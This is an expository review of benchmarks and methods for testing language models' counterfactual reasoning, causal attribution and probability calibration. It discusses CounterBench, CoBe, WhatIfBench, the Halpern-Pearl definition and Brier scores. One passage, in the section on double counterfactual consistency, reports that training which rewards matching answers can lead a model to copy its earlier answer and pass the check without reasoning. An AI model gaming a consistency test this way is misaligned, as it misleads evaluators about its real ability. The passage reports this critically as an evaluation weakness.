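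A longer 2025 version of *CounterBench* by Chen, Singh and colleagues works through an example question. Nuv causes three events, Splee, Blen and Druk. Plog happens when Druk doesn't, and it causes Skrim. Either Skrim or Druk causes Zimb, which causes Yurd, which causes Wrox. The question is whether Wrox would happen without Nuv and Splee. The answer is yes, because Druk doesn't happen without Nuv, so Plog does, and it leads through Skrim, Zimb and Yurd to Wrox. In the paper's example of a wrong answer, the model wrote out the causal graph, dropped the "not" before Druk and concluded that nothing would happen. The complaint applies to this question, because the answer follows from the stated rules and the two changes. Other questions add an observation, which can require some inference.

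The prompt had a large effect on accuracy. One prompt, CausalCoT, tells the model to write out the graph, classify the question and put it into formal notation before calculating. Another, CoIn, tells the model to list the facts, infer what must have been true, apply the change, work forward one event at a time and check the result.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
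| Plain question | 52.8% | 68.0% | 51.9% |
| CausalCoT | 75.8% | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| CoIn | 89.4% | 89.9% | 91.8% |

Guessing would score 50%, and two doctoral students who specialized in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five question types. Chen and colleagues found that 86% of the mistakes models made with CausalCoT came after the model had set up the problem correctly. This fits the four-stage study, in which models also drew the graph well but struggled with the final outcome.

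*The Illusion of What If* reports higher CounterBench scores for newer models. Six leading models of 2026 scored between 76.7% (Qwen3-Max) and 85.7% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro), with GPT-5.5 at 83.6%. Clarke and colleagues had found that every GPT model they tested scored about 50%, so a problem with their prompts or scoring is now the more likely explanation for that result. But their random forest, which doesn't reason about causes, scored 79.1%. The newer models' scores are therefore weak evidence of counterfactual reasoning.

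Question writers also need to check that the story is possible. In one worked example in the CoIn prompt, Pexu causes Kraz, Pexu without Kraz causes Hwax, and someone observed Hwax. If each event happens exactly when its stated causes do, Hwax can never happen, because Pexu never happens without Kraz. A program that solves the equations before printing the question would catch this.

### Rewriting a story

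When a model rewrites a story to include a hypothetical change, its version shows which other facts it treats as dependent on that change. In *CoBe*, Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues had models rewrite 2,377 short scenarios in this way. In one scenario, Professor Vance has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he listens to classical music on the drive to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a rare comet. Playing music would not have kept the clouds away, but in Gemini 3.1 Pro's version, he plays a symphony and gets a brilliant view.

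Each scenario has a list of facts that should stay the same and another of facts that should change. Where they apply, other checks cover connecting words such as "because" and "despite", whether quantities move in the right direction, and unstated background conditions. A rewrite must pass every check. GPT-5.4 Pro passed 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-27B passed 48.5%. The models' most common error was to alter facts that the change could not have affected.

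Some of those errors depend on how one reads the question. The answer key follows Pearl's rule that changing an event does not change its causes. In one scenario, steel with a high carbon content becomes brittle and fractures, and the model is asked to describe what would have happened "had the alloy not fractured". Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that the carbon content was within normal limits. According to the key, the steel should still be brittle but not fracture. Many readers would find Opus's version more natural, because people often use such a sentence to ask how things could have gone differently. The researchers tried three wordings of each request, but all three have this ambiguity.

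In another item, the model has to rewrite a story so that parking is plentiful. In the original, the narrator hears that parking near a temple fills up early and leaves home before sunrise. GPT-5.4 Pro had the narrator leave after sunrise instead, which is marked as an error in the answer key because the ceremony is still in the morning. But the original text gives good reason to think the narrator left so early because of the parking.

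The grading was also strict. Claude Opus 4.7 judged all the rewrites. When the researchers compared its verdicts with those of three experts on 100 rewrites by one model, it agreed with the majority on 77. In 21 of the 23 disagreements, it rejected a rewrite that the majority had accepted. The published error rates imply that the experts accepted 67 rewrites and the judge only 48. If the judge had the same error rates across the whole benchmark, the leading models' average of 53.9% would be about 76% by the experts' standard.

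Raghavan and colleagues defend the judge, arguing that some rewrites required specialist knowledge, for instance of chemical reactions, and that the experts overlooked misplaced connecting words. The experts were unanimous on only 65 of the 100 rewrites, so their majority verdict isn't a firm standard either. The benchmark shows that leading models do make mistakes like the one about the comet, but it gives only a rough idea of how often.

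### Premises that contradict known facts

A counterfactual premise is usually false, and a model has to reason from it without discarding all its other knowledge. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder, 2025) uses the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" To reach the expected answer, Italy, a model must set aside the fact that Paris is in France but still use the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

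The main experiment used yes/no questions about whether one event causes another. Before each question, the model received a statement that related in one of four ways to its existing knowledge.

| Statement | Example | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms a known fact | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds a fact | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve his health? | 60% to 75% |
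| Contradicts a known fact | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cactuses grow? | Close to 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | High, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

The models were GPT-4o, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and GPT-5 with extended reasoning. Training GPT-4o on 160 similar examples raised its accuracy to about 90% when the statement added a fact, but helped only slightly when the statement contradicted one.

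Accuracy near 50% could mean that models rely on learned facts instead of the stated premise, and Yamin and colleagues did see answers switch between the two. But the cactus question has another possible answer, because heavy rain might drown the cactuses already growing in deserts even if it made the deserts expand. The answer key is based on the new link and leaves out this direct effect. Having people answer the same questions would show how much of the difficulty comes from this ambiguity.

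Formal logic leaves less room for disagreement. If all pigs can fly and Percy is a pig, it follows that Percy can fly, even though real pigs can't. *Flying Pigs, FaR and Beyond* (2025) tested 11 models on six datasets and found that accuracy fell by an average of 14% when the premises contradicted known facts. It proposes a prompt that has the model flag such conflicts before it reasons.

Programming languages allow an even stricter test, because the tester can redefine their symbols. *Exploring the question "Can large language models (LLMs) condition their reasoning..."* (2026), from the research institute CosmicAI, describes a study in which researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols such as "+" and "−" or, in another version, replaced the symbols with characters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script. Of 11 models, only Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably predicted what the programs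 would do, and even it failed when they had nested loops or other complicated structures. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so the best current models may do much better.

These tests check whether a model can reason consistently from a premise. They don't require it to infer anything from a past outcome, so a model could pass them all and still give the clinic patient's family the wrong figure.

### Changing a question and changing it back

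Testers can also look for mistakes without an answer key. *Better Think Thrice* proposes a method called double counterfactual consistency. A model answers a question, changes one of the question's conditions and answers again, then undoes the change and answers a third time. The third answer should match the first.

In one example, a shop sells 40 televisions, of which a quarter are smart TVs, an eighth are analog and the rest are OLED. The model Phi-4 correctly answered that the shop sold 25 OLED sets. It then generated a scenario in which a promotion raised smart TV sales by five while the total stayed at 40, which left 20 OLED sets. When it removed the promotion from the scenario, it got 25 again and passed the test.

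Phi-4 failed on a question about a child who has 62 toys. It first worked out that 14 of them are bouncy balls, then changed the total to 70 and got 22. To restore the original question, it changed the total back to 62 but also reduced the number of stuffed animals from 8 to 6, so it got 16 balls instead of 14.

A model can pass this test without reasoning well. Normally it does all three parts in one continuous response, so it can simply copy its original answer when it reaches the restored question. Copying becomes more likely if training rewards the model whenever the two answers match. After extra training of this kind, Llama 3.2-3B answered a question about a man who reveals his age only if he is at least 63 years older than Sydney, and whose age counts as 0 otherwise. He is only 5 years older, but the model answered 55 instead of 0. It then failed to undo its own change and answered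 55 again, so it passed the test despite getting almost every step wrong.

The researchers recommend stopping such training early. If copying is a serious concern, they suggest running the three parts as separate conversations and passing only each part's answer to the next. This prevents the model from seeing its original answer when it reaches the last part, but it takes more computing time.

Two weaknesses remain even with separate conversations. The restored question is the same as the original, so a model can answer it correctly after getting the changed version wrong. The model also chooses the change, and could pick one that has no effect on the answer, such as the color of the televisions. A tester can address both by writing the change and its reversal, and by grading the answer to the changed question. That grading requires an answer key, which the method was meant to avoid.

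The method looks more useful as a filter. The researchers had small open models repeat the whole process until the original and final answers matched, which took about four attempts on average. Compared with plain questions and prompts with worked examples, this usually improved accuracy on altered math problems, but results on altered programming problems were mixed. Nobody tested simply repeating the plain question until two answers agree, so it isn't clear how much the counterfactual step contributes.

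### Open-ended what-if questions

No answer key can list all the reasonable answers to a question such as "What if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" WhatIfBench, the benchmark in *The Illusion of What If*, has 220 such questions. Its creators chose them from 611 candidates from websites such as xkcd's *What If?*, Worldbuilding Stack Exchange and Quora. The benchmark has 113 questions about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 that combine the two.

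GPT-5.4 grades each answer in four steps:

1. It divides the answer into separate statements and connects them in a graph, with labels such as "cause", "contrast" and "background".
2. For each causal link, it decides whether the answer's text explicitly supports the link. The share of supported links is the edge score.
3. It rates the answer from 1 to 10 on each item of a rubric written for that question. The items cover matters such as staying with the premise, explaining the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. The average, rescaled to 100, is the rubric score.
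4. It averages the edge and rubric scores to get the final score.

| Model | Edge score | Rubric score | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 |

Four smaller models scored between 40.8 and 44.4. Answers that only restated the question scored 6.0, close to the minimum of 5. Asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by at most one point. Prompting it with CausalCoT raised its score to 67.3.

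The researchers also counted the problems in weak answers, meaning those with a final score below 60. An answer could have several problems.

| Model | Drifts from the premise | Missing or unsupported causal links | Broken chain of consequences | Missing mechanism | Misses rubric requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 49% | 42% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 61% | 41% | 35% | 28% |
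| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 39% | 62% | 47% | 48% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 36% | 70% | 37% | 30% | 41% |
| Qwen3-Max | 39% | 60% | 55% | 57% | 45% |
| GLM-5.1 | 39% | 67% | 49% | 48% | 47% |

Missing or unsupported causal links were the most common problem for every model. But the scoring makes this result more likely, because unsupported links lower the edge score, which is half of the final score. Answers with many unsupported links are therefore more likely to count as weak. The percentages also don't measure how often a model gives a weak answer.

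The edge score measures whether the text supports a link, not whether the link is true. Suppose an answer claims that without the Moon the tides would be higher, because the Moon holds the oceans down. This link is false, but it would count as supported because the text states it explicitly. The answer would lose points only on the rubric, and only if the judge noticed the mistake.

A link can also fail because the judge is strict. Human auditors found that about 90% of the links GPT-5.4 extracted were valid, as were 93% to 95% of the causal relations. Yet the judge, which was told to answer "no" by default, found support for only 54% to 66% of the causal links. A low edge score may therefore reflect causal steps that the answer doesn't spell out but an ordinary reader would accept.

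GPT-5.4 was the judge and might have favored GPT-5.5. The paper's appendix checks for this by repeating the evaluation with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge. The six models ranked in the same order, and their final scores changed by 0.63 points on average and 1.57 at most, so neither judge gave its own company's model a noticeable advantage. GPT-5.5 scored 65.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 58.9. The check can't detect preferences that the two judges share, such as for a particular style of explanation.

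Comparing the automatic scores with human scores is a better way to look for shared preferences. The table lists the correlations and the average difference, in points out of 100, between two scores for the same answer.

| Score | Correlation between human raters | Correlation between GPT-5.4 and humans | Average difference between human raters | Average difference between GPT-5.4 and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
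| Edge | 0.92 | 0.81 | 7.5 | 10.1 |
| Rubric | 0.92 | 0.88 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Final | 0.94 | 0.83 | 3.7 | 5.9 |

The automatic scores agree fairly closely with human judgment, though less closely than the raters agree with one another. An average difference of 5.9 points makes the scores unreliable for comparing two answers with similar scores, but it matters less for averages over all 220 questions.

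Even if the grading were accurate, it would be unclear what WhatIfBench measures. The models' ranking on it had a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a general measure of ability, compared with 0.37 for CounterBench. Six models are too few to be sure, but a correlation that high suggests that much of the score reflects general knowledge and thoroughness. A tester could check this by asking the same models to explain real events and grading those explanations in the same way. If the gaps between the models stayed the same, the what-if premise would add little to the test.

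## Testing causal attribution

A severe patient at the clinic took the treatment and recovered. The treatment raises the recovery rate of severe patients from 30% to 50%, so it tends to cause recovery. But it may not have caused this patient's recovery, because the patient could be among the 30% who would have recovered without it.

Philosophers distinguish claims about general tendencies, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims about actual causation, which concern events that have already happened, such as "Fred's smoking caused his lung cancer". *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) points out that most causal benchmarks for language models, including CLadder and Corr2Cause, test only general tendencies, so a model could do well on them and still blame the wrong person for an accident.

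### Two cases that defeat the but-for test

The simplest test of actual causation is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without the candidate cause. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2012) gives the example of a forest so wet that a fire needs both lightning and a dropped match. Removing either one prevents the fire, so both pass the test. Everything that passes is a cause, though the test misses some causes.

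- **Overdetermination:** the wood is dry, so lightning or a match would be enough, and both occur. The fire would have started without the lightning, and it would have started without the match. According to the test, neither caused it.
- **Pre-emption:** Ana poisons a man's coffee. Bruno was ready to do it if she hadn't. The man would have died without Ana's poison, so according to the test she didn't cause his death.

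*AUDITA* (2026), a system for tracing harm in groups of AI agents, uses an alternative from law called the NESS test. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. Lightning in the dry forest counts as a cause because it alone was enough to start the fire.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition keeps the idea of removing the cause but allows some of the other facts to stay as they were. In Halpern's later version, an event caused an outcome if it meets three conditions:

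1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some set of other facts, possibly empty, such that if we hold those facts at their actual values and change the event, the outcome no longer happens.
3. No smaller part of the event would meet the second condition by itself.

Ana's poisoning meets all three conditions. She poisoned the coffee and the man died. If we hold fixed the fact that Bruno added no poison and remove Ana's, the man lives. Her act is a single event, so it has no smaller part to consider. Bruno fails the first condition because he never poisoned anything.

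The dry forest case is harder. If the lightning is removed and the match is kept, the forest still burns, so the lightning alone doesn't qualify as a cause. Removing both prevents the fire, so together they are the cause and each is only part of it. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition also allows other facts to be changed from their actual values, and it counts the lightning as a cause by itself. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) lists several further refinements by other philosophers. An answer key for "Did the lightning cause the fire?" therefore has to include the definition it uses.

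Far too many things can also count as causes under these definitions. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) describes a robot that pushes a block while an obstacle sits behind it. The obstacle's position counts as a cause of the block's movement, whether the obstacle is 30 meters away or 3 million, because an obstacle in front would have stopped the block. Similarly, if you neglect your flowers and they wither, the Queen of England's failure to water them counts as a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock address this by ranking possible situations by how normal they are, so that far-fetched alternatives count for less.

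*Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a small test of two chatbots, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, on nine diagrams of the philosophers' puzzles, and describes their answers as often excellent. However, many of these puzzles are famous, so the models' training data may have included discussions of them.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

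In the clinic, nobody knows what would have happened to a particular patient, so the best answer to an attribution question is a probability. Pearl defined two:

- **Probability of necessity:** for a patient who took the treatment and recovered, the probability that the patient would not have recovered without it. In symbols, P(R(0)=0 | T=1, R=1), where R(0) is the outcome without treatment.
- **Probability of sufficiency:** for a patient who went untreated and did not recover, the probability that treatment would have worked, or P(R(1)=1 | T=0, R=0). This is what the untreated patient's family wanted to know, and the clinic's table puts it between 2/7 and 5/7.

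The probability of necessity has a range for the same reason. Of every 100 severe patients who are treated, 50 recover. Of those 50, 20 needed the treatment if it never harms anyone (a probability of 0.4), 35 if a patient's outcomes with and without treatment are unrelated (0.7), and all 50 if treatment harms as many patients as the table allows (1). The clinic's numbers are consistent with any value from 0.4 to 1, so a court could not determine from them whether the treatment was more likely than not to have been necessary.

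If treatment never harms, there is also a formula:

Probability of necessity = [P(R=1) − P(R=1 | do(T=0))] / P(T=1, R=1)

Whether a treated patient who recovered needed the treatment is a good test question when the patient's severity is unknown. Of every 100 patients at the clinic, 64 recover, and 55 would recover if nobody got treatment, so the treatment accounts for 9 recoveries. Since 29 patients take the treatment and recover, the probability that a given one of them needed it to recover is 9/29, or about 0.31. A model that ignores severity might use the untreated patients' recovery rate of 70% instead of 55% and get −6/29, which can't be a probability.

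### Computing the probabilities from a model's answers

Researchers can also calculate these probabilities from a model's answers and compare them with the true ones. *Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, NeurIPS 2024) did this with three OpenAI models. In its simplest problem, the cause is that a number is divisible by 3 and the effect is that it is divisible by 6. A model first judged whether each number from 1 to 400 was divisible by 6, then judged again supposing that the number's divisibility by 3 had been different. The true probability of necessity is 1, because no number is divisible by 6 without being divisible by 3. The true probability of sufficiency is 0.5, because the number must also be even. GPT-4's answers implied 0.984 for necessity and 0.505 for sufficiency.

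GPT-3.5 was almost perfect on the direct questions for numbers up to 50, but its error rate on the counterfactual ones was above 25%. On two harder problems, about sums of integers and sharing candy, no model's estimates matched both true values.

Small errors have a large effect on this measure. Only 66 of the 400 numbers are divisible by 6, and none would be if no number were divisible by 3. If 5% of the counterfactual answers are wrong, about 20 numbers are wrongly counted as still divisible by 6, and the estimate falls from 66/66 to 46/66, or 0.70. If 20% are wrong, the estimate becomes negative, as González and Nori found in simulations. The questions are also strange as tests of causation, since 10 could not have been divisible by 3, and it would be reasonable for an answer to reject the premise.

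Errors can also cancel out. If a model wrongly calls a cause necessary in one case and wrongly calls it unnecessary in another, the average can still be correct. GPT-2 was far too weak to do the arithmetic in the sums problem reliably, yet it got the probability of necessity right, though not the probability of sufficiency. A successor, *Reasoning Elicitation in Language Models via Counterfactual Feedback* (2024), therefore checks necessity and sufficiency case by case and counts each error separately.

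Models of that period did badly when they had to work out the probabilities themselves. In Chen and colleagues' 2024 evaluation of 46 causal tasks, GPT-4 had the highest average accuracy on both necessity (14.5%) and sufficiency (12.6%).

Questions only about whether something was necessary or sufficient are easier. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) includes 58 of them, and Gemini 2.0 Flash got 71% right, where guessing would give 50%. It usually recalled the definitions correctly but misread the causal links in the story. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) describes a related mistake, in which models assume a cause was necessary even when another sufficient cause was present.

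The answers to such questions can depend on a few words. Most of the 58 items come from an earlier collection, and three experts changed six of its answers, in some cases after rewording the story. In one item, Reagent X dissolves a crystal on contact, and if X misses the crystal, Sam adds Reagent Y, which also works. Adding X was not necessary if Sam would have added Y anyway. In the revised version, Sam adds Y only if X has been added and has missed the crystal. Without X, neither reagent would have reached the crystal, so the correct answer changed from "no" to "yes".

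### Comparing models with people

Most tests of attribution use stories from psychology experiments and compare models' answers with people's. For *MoCa* (2023), Nie, Zhang and colleagues took 144 causal stories from 20 papers and collected 25 yes/no answers to each. In one, a merry-go-round horse can support only one child. Suzy is on it, and Billy climbs on although he isn't allowed to. The horse breaks, and people tend to agree that Billy caused it to break, though it took the weight of both children to break it.

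The stories differ in whether the outcome needs every cause or just one, and in five other ways.

| Factor | How the stories differ | People's usual tendency |
|---|---|---|
| Normality | The event was normal or abnormal | Pick the abnormal event |
| Type of norm | The norm is a rule or a usual pattern | Pick the event that broke a rule |
| Awareness | The person did or didn't know what might happen | Judge the person who knew more harshly |
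| Action or omission | The person did something or failed to do it | Pick the person who acted |
| Timing | The event came earlier, later or at the same time | Pick the later event, unless an earlier one set it in motion |

Nie and colleagues labeled a story "ambiguous" if between 40% and 60% of people answered yes, which resulted in 48 stories labeled "yes", 50 "no" and 46 "ambiguous". GPT-4 did best, matching the label 43.1% of the time, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Always answering "no" would have matched 35% of the time.

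The study also measured how each factor affected the answers. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to answer "yes" about an abnormal event than a normal one. One version of GPT-3.5 had an even stronger tendency to do this, while the smallest models had none. That version and ChatGPT also reacted more to unusual events than to broken rules, whereas people reacted more to broken rules. These figures compare averages over different stories, which may differ in other ways too. Changing only the rule within a story would give a cleaner estimate.

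BIG-Bench Hard, a widely used set of difficult tasks, includes 187 similar questions, 141 about causes and 46 about intentions. Each is labeled "yes" or "no", and people averaged 69.6%. The correct answer is the one most people gave, so if 60% of people answer "yes" to a question, the average person scores 60% on it. A model that scores 75% is therefore better than a typical person at predicting the majority answer, but not necessarily better at finding causes.

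Kazemi and colleagues brought back the "ambiguous" label in their harder version, which combines 142 judgment questions adapted from *MoCa* with the 58 on necessity and sufficiency. GPT-4o scored 54.0% on the whole set, and the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 scored 54.0% and 54.5%. Guessing would give 38%. Extended reasoning greatly improved scores on many of the benchmark's other tasks but barely changed them here.

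On the judgment questions alone, Gemini 2.0 Flash was right 45% of the time. It missed 44 of the 45 ambiguous stories, 24 of the 49 labeled "no" and only 10 of the 48 labeled "yes", so it found causes more readily than people did. But some of the ambiguous labels are doubtful. In one story, 15 of 25 people answered "yes". The Wilson interval for the share of the wider population who would answer "yes" runs from 41% to 77%, so another 25 people could easily have produced the label "yes".

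*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found closer agreement between models and people on a different task, which was to estimate probabilities in small causal systems rather than decide which past event to hold responsible. Reasoning step by step brought the models that had agreed least with people closer to them, up to a rank correlation of about 0.85.

### Walking a model through the theory

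Zhang and colleagues tried to improve attribution with a fixed procedure. The model lists the events in a story, then judges whether each one was a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definition, was necessary or sufficient, broke a norm, and was intentional. Rules based on psychological findings turn these judgments into an answer. For instance, when an outcome needed several events together, one of them counts as the cause if it broke a norm or was intentional.

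In one story, Janet's job is to oil a factory's machines, and she forgets to oil one. Kate, who works in human resources, notices but doesn't oil it either, and the machine breaks down. Kate broke no norm, but she knowingly did nothing, so her inaction counts as a cause under the rules, which matches the human answer.

The researchers built a benchmark of 1,093 stories, most of which GPT-4o adapted from BIG-Bench Hard. The table shows accuracy when the model was asked a plain question, when it first listed and classified the events, and when the rules were added.

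| Model | Plain question | Events classified | Rules added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 64.3% | 71.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7% | 60.9% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57.1% | 58.9% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 58.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 67.6% |

Always answering "yes" would score 53.8%, and four people averaged 65.75% on a sample of 100 stories. For most of these models, the gain came almost entirely from the rules about how people judge. Working through the formal definition helped little by itself, and Zhang and colleagues separately found that few models properly used that step.

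The benchmark also favors the procedure. The adapted stories kept the original answers, and the researchers checked that their rules gave those answers for every story. A model that classified the events perfectly would therefore score 100% on these stories whether or not people agreed with the answers. The improvement on the original BIG-Bench Hard questions is better evidence because those answers came from experiments with people. The improvement there ranged from 3 points for DeepSeek-V3 to 12 for GPT-4o. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may need less help.

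### Agreement with people or with a definition

In a story that Kazemi and colleagues discuss, a company's computer deletes dangerous spam whenever two people are logged in at once. Company policy allows only Alice to log in during the morning. One day Zoe breaks the policy and logs in at 9 am, as Alice does, and the spam is deleted. Without either login the spam would have remained, so each was a cause by the but-for test. According to the researchers, people tend to hold that Zoe caused the deletion and Alice didn't. They criticize Gemini 2.0 Flash for answering that Alice was a cause, but the answer key printed with the example gives the same answer. People's general tendency to single out rule-breakers as causes doesn't establish how most people would answer about a particular story.

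Researchers disagree about whether a model should share this tendency. Halpern and Hitchcock treat normality as part of what people mean by a cause. Without it, the Queen of England's failure to water your flowers would count as a cause of their death. A model that explains an accident to a jury or a customer also needs to identify the causes they will find relevant. By contrast, *AUDITA* argues that an audit must not inherit people's sensitivity to how prominent a contributor seems. Someone who wants to control when the computer deletes email needs to know that stopping either login would have prevented the deletion. The policy matters for deciding whom to blame, which is a separate question.

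Existing tests judge causal attribution by different standards. BIG-Bench Hard asks how "a typical person" would answer, according to the task description quoted in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). The benchmark in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) marks causal claims, including claims about pre-emption, as valid or invalid by Pearl's formal standard. A model could do well on one and badly on the other without being inconsistent, so a tester has to state in the question which standard applies.

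Asking for both is safer. A tester can ask whether the spam would have disappeared without Alice's login, whether her login was a cause under a stated definition, and what percentage of people would call it a cause. The tester should score the percentage against the share of people who did call it a cause, not just against the majority's answer, and compare the error with that of always answering 50%. In *MoCa*, the small model Alpaca-7B had the lowest average error on these shares, although it was no better than chance at telling the "yes" stories from the "no" stories.

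The tester can then swap the policy so that only Zoe is allowed to log in. The predicted percentage for Alice should rise, while the answer to the but-for question should stay the same. The tester can run a similar check in the clinic example, using the untreated patient who did not recover. If the doctor broke a rule by withholding treatment, people may be quicker to call the doctor the cause, but the probability that treatment would have worked doesn't change.

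## Testing stated probabilities against outcomes

If a model gives the clinic's next patient with a severe case a 50% chance of recovery, that one patient's outcome can't show whether 50% was right. To judge a model's probabilities, a tester needs many forecasts, their outcomes, and a scoring rule that doesn't reward exaggeration.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model could give this patient a 50% chance of recovery for two reasons. If it has read the clinic's table, the 50% can come from the recorded recovery rate, and rereading the table won't reduce the remaining uncertainty, which is about the world. If it hasn't read the table, it may answer 50% because it has no information about the rate. This uncertainty comes from a gap in the model's knowledge, and more information would reduce it.

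A model might give a severe patient a 50% chance of recovering with the treatment because it takes that rate as given, or because it treats every possible rate as equally likely. A tester can find out which by adding that the last ten severe patients who took the treatment all recovered. In the first case, the model should keep its answer. In the second, it should raise its answer to 11/12, or about 92%.

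### The Brier score

The Brier score for a single forecast is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A test averages this score over all the forecasts, and a lower average is better.

- **Always saying 0.9:** 0.7 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25
- **Always saying 0.7:** 0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

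If the true probability is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so stating the true probability gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Some reasonable-looking rules lack this property. For example, if the tester averaged the difference between p and o without squaring it, the model would score best by claiming certainty.

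| Stated probability | Expected Brier score | Expected plain difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred, is also proper. Its penalty for confident mistakes is much larger than the Brier score's. When an event given a 0% probability happens, the Brier score is 1 and the logarithmic score is infinite.

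Some leaderboards convert the average Brier score to an index, 100 × (1 − √Brier), so that higher is better. Epoch AI explains that 100% on this scale is perfect and 50% corresponds to an uninformed guess.

### Calibration and discrimination

To draw a calibration curve, a tester groups the forecasts by stated probability and plots the share of events that happened in each group. If that share matches the stated probability in every group, the points lie on the diagonal. A model whose 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time is overconfident. Each group needs many forecasts. With 20 forecasts of 70%, the share that come true has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even a well-calibrated model could easily get 60% or 80%.

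A model can be perfectly calibrated and still not help with decisions. Under the doctors' usual habits, 64% of the clinic's patients recover, so a model that predicted 64% for everyone would be perfectly calibrated. So would a second model that used each patient's severity and treatment to predict 90%, 80%, 50% or 30%, but only the second model's forecasts would help a doctor decide which patients to watch closely. The Brier score, where lower is better, reflects this difference. It is 0.230 for the first model and 0.194 for the second.

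The first model lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one that didn't, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is 0.5 for the first model and 0.72 for the second.

Poor calibration is the easier fault to repair. If a model's 90% forecasts come true 70% of the time, its users can read every 90% as 70%. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), from the investment firm Bridgewater, describes a forecasting system that applies similar statistical corrections. But a comparison can be unfair if only one side's forecasts are corrected. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that models had matched human forecasters, discusses a test on 177 questions where a model's Brier score was 0.0999 and the human crowd's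 was 0.0952. A correction called Platt scaling, applied only to the model's forecasts, improved its score to 0.0934.

### Getting a probability out of a model

The simplest way to get a probability from a model is to ask for one. This works with any model and any event, and the model can reason before it answers. Metaculus, a forecasting website, has its own bots write down the time left, what will happen if nothing changes, and one scenario for each outcome before they give a percentage. But the number may depend on how the request is worded, and models tend to give round numbers.

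A second method uses the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word). If a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.62 and "No" 0.31, the tester can divide 0.62 by their sum, 0.93, to get a probability of 0.67 for "Yes". This takes a single run and gives finely graded figures. But some companies don't reveal these probabilities, and the method works badly for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The reasoning has usually settled the answer by the time the model states it, so the probability of the answer it gives is close to 1 even if the reasoning could easily have gone the other way.

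The third method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. This captures the variation in the reasoning and doesn't require access to the model's internals, but twenty runs use twenty times as much compute as one. It also can't detect errors that the model makes every time, and such errors were common in Yanjie He's test on 40 policies.

Agreement and token probabilities both measure how likely the model is to give an answer, which can differ from how likely the event is. Suppose a tester asks 20 times whether a patient with a mild case who takes the treatment will recover. If the recovery rate is 90% and the model estimates it correctly, it should predict recovery every time, so the agreement is 100%. These two methods are therefore better suited to measuring a model's uncertainty about its own knowledge. A stated probability is the natural choice for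 uncertainty about the world, and averaging the numbers from several runs reduces noise.

### Forecasting real events

Forecasts about the real world are hard to test fairly because the answers leak. In a backtest, the tester asks about events that are already over and tries to keep the outcomes from the model. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists two ways this can fail: the tester may be wrong about when the model's training data ends, and a search engine may give an article the wrong date, so a search for old news returns the outcome.

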